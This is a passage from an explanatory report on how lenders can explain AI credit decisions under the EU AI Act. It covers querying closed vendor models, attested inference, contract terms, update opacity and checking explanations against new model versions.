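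The paper also proposes that a system in difficulty should fall back from its full model to a smaller one, then to an interpretable one, and finally to fixed rules. In lending, someone refused a loan during a disruption could then get a more exact reason than someone refused on a normal day.

### Closed vendor models

Article 86 puts the duty to explain on the deployer, so a lender that buys its model still owes the applicant an explanation. The vendor may refuse to reveal the model's weights, but the lender can still learn a good deal by querying the model. Suppose it returns only "approve" or "refuse", and lower debts never count against an applicant. The lender can test half the original debt, then keep halving the range that contains the cutoff between the two decisions. Seven queries are enough to find this cutoff to within half a percentage point of income.

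Queries are less useful for ruling out faults that depend on an unusual input or a combination of many fields. Besides audits at the vendor's premises, Shakhovska and colleagues suggest running tests in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that keeps the weights hidden. Another option is attested inference, in which the computer supplies cryptographic proof of which model produced an output. This would address the risk that a vendor shows auditors one model and uses another for customers.

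A lender has the most influence before it signs the contract, so it should ask then for raw scores as well as decisions, permission to submit altered applications, a version number with every output, and access to old versions for as long as applicants can complain. If a vendor refuses all of these, the lender will find it hard to defend the reasons it gives, even if the vendor's accuracy figures are good.

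### Model updates

An explanation can stop being true when the model changes. The philosopher Joshua Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for situations in which people cannot tell how or why an update has changed a model's outputs, even if they understood the previous version well.

A new version of a model can be as accurate as the old one and still decide many cases differently. Suppose each version gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases right. They agree on every case if they make the same 100 errors, but disagree on 200 cases if they have no errors in common. A lender that compared only the accuracy figures could not tell which had happened.

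Under the AI Act, a substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new assessment of compliance. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance do not count as substantial modifications. For systems already on the market when the rules take effect, the test is whether the design has changed significantly. Monthly retraining on new data may well not meet that test, even if the model starts to rely on different factors.

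The lender can check this directly by keeping a fixed set of past applications and the altered copies its analyst used for explanations, and running them all through each new version before release. Some changes will be improvements, so a different result is a reason to investigate, but not necessarily to reject the update.

The same test can show whether the lender's earlier advice still holds under the new version. Suppose 1,000 refused applicants received letters giving a debt level at which the lender would have approved them. If the new version would approve 930 of them at that level, the other 70 may be paying off debts to reach a target that no longer applies. The lender could honour the old targets for a fixed period or write to those 70 people before they apply again.
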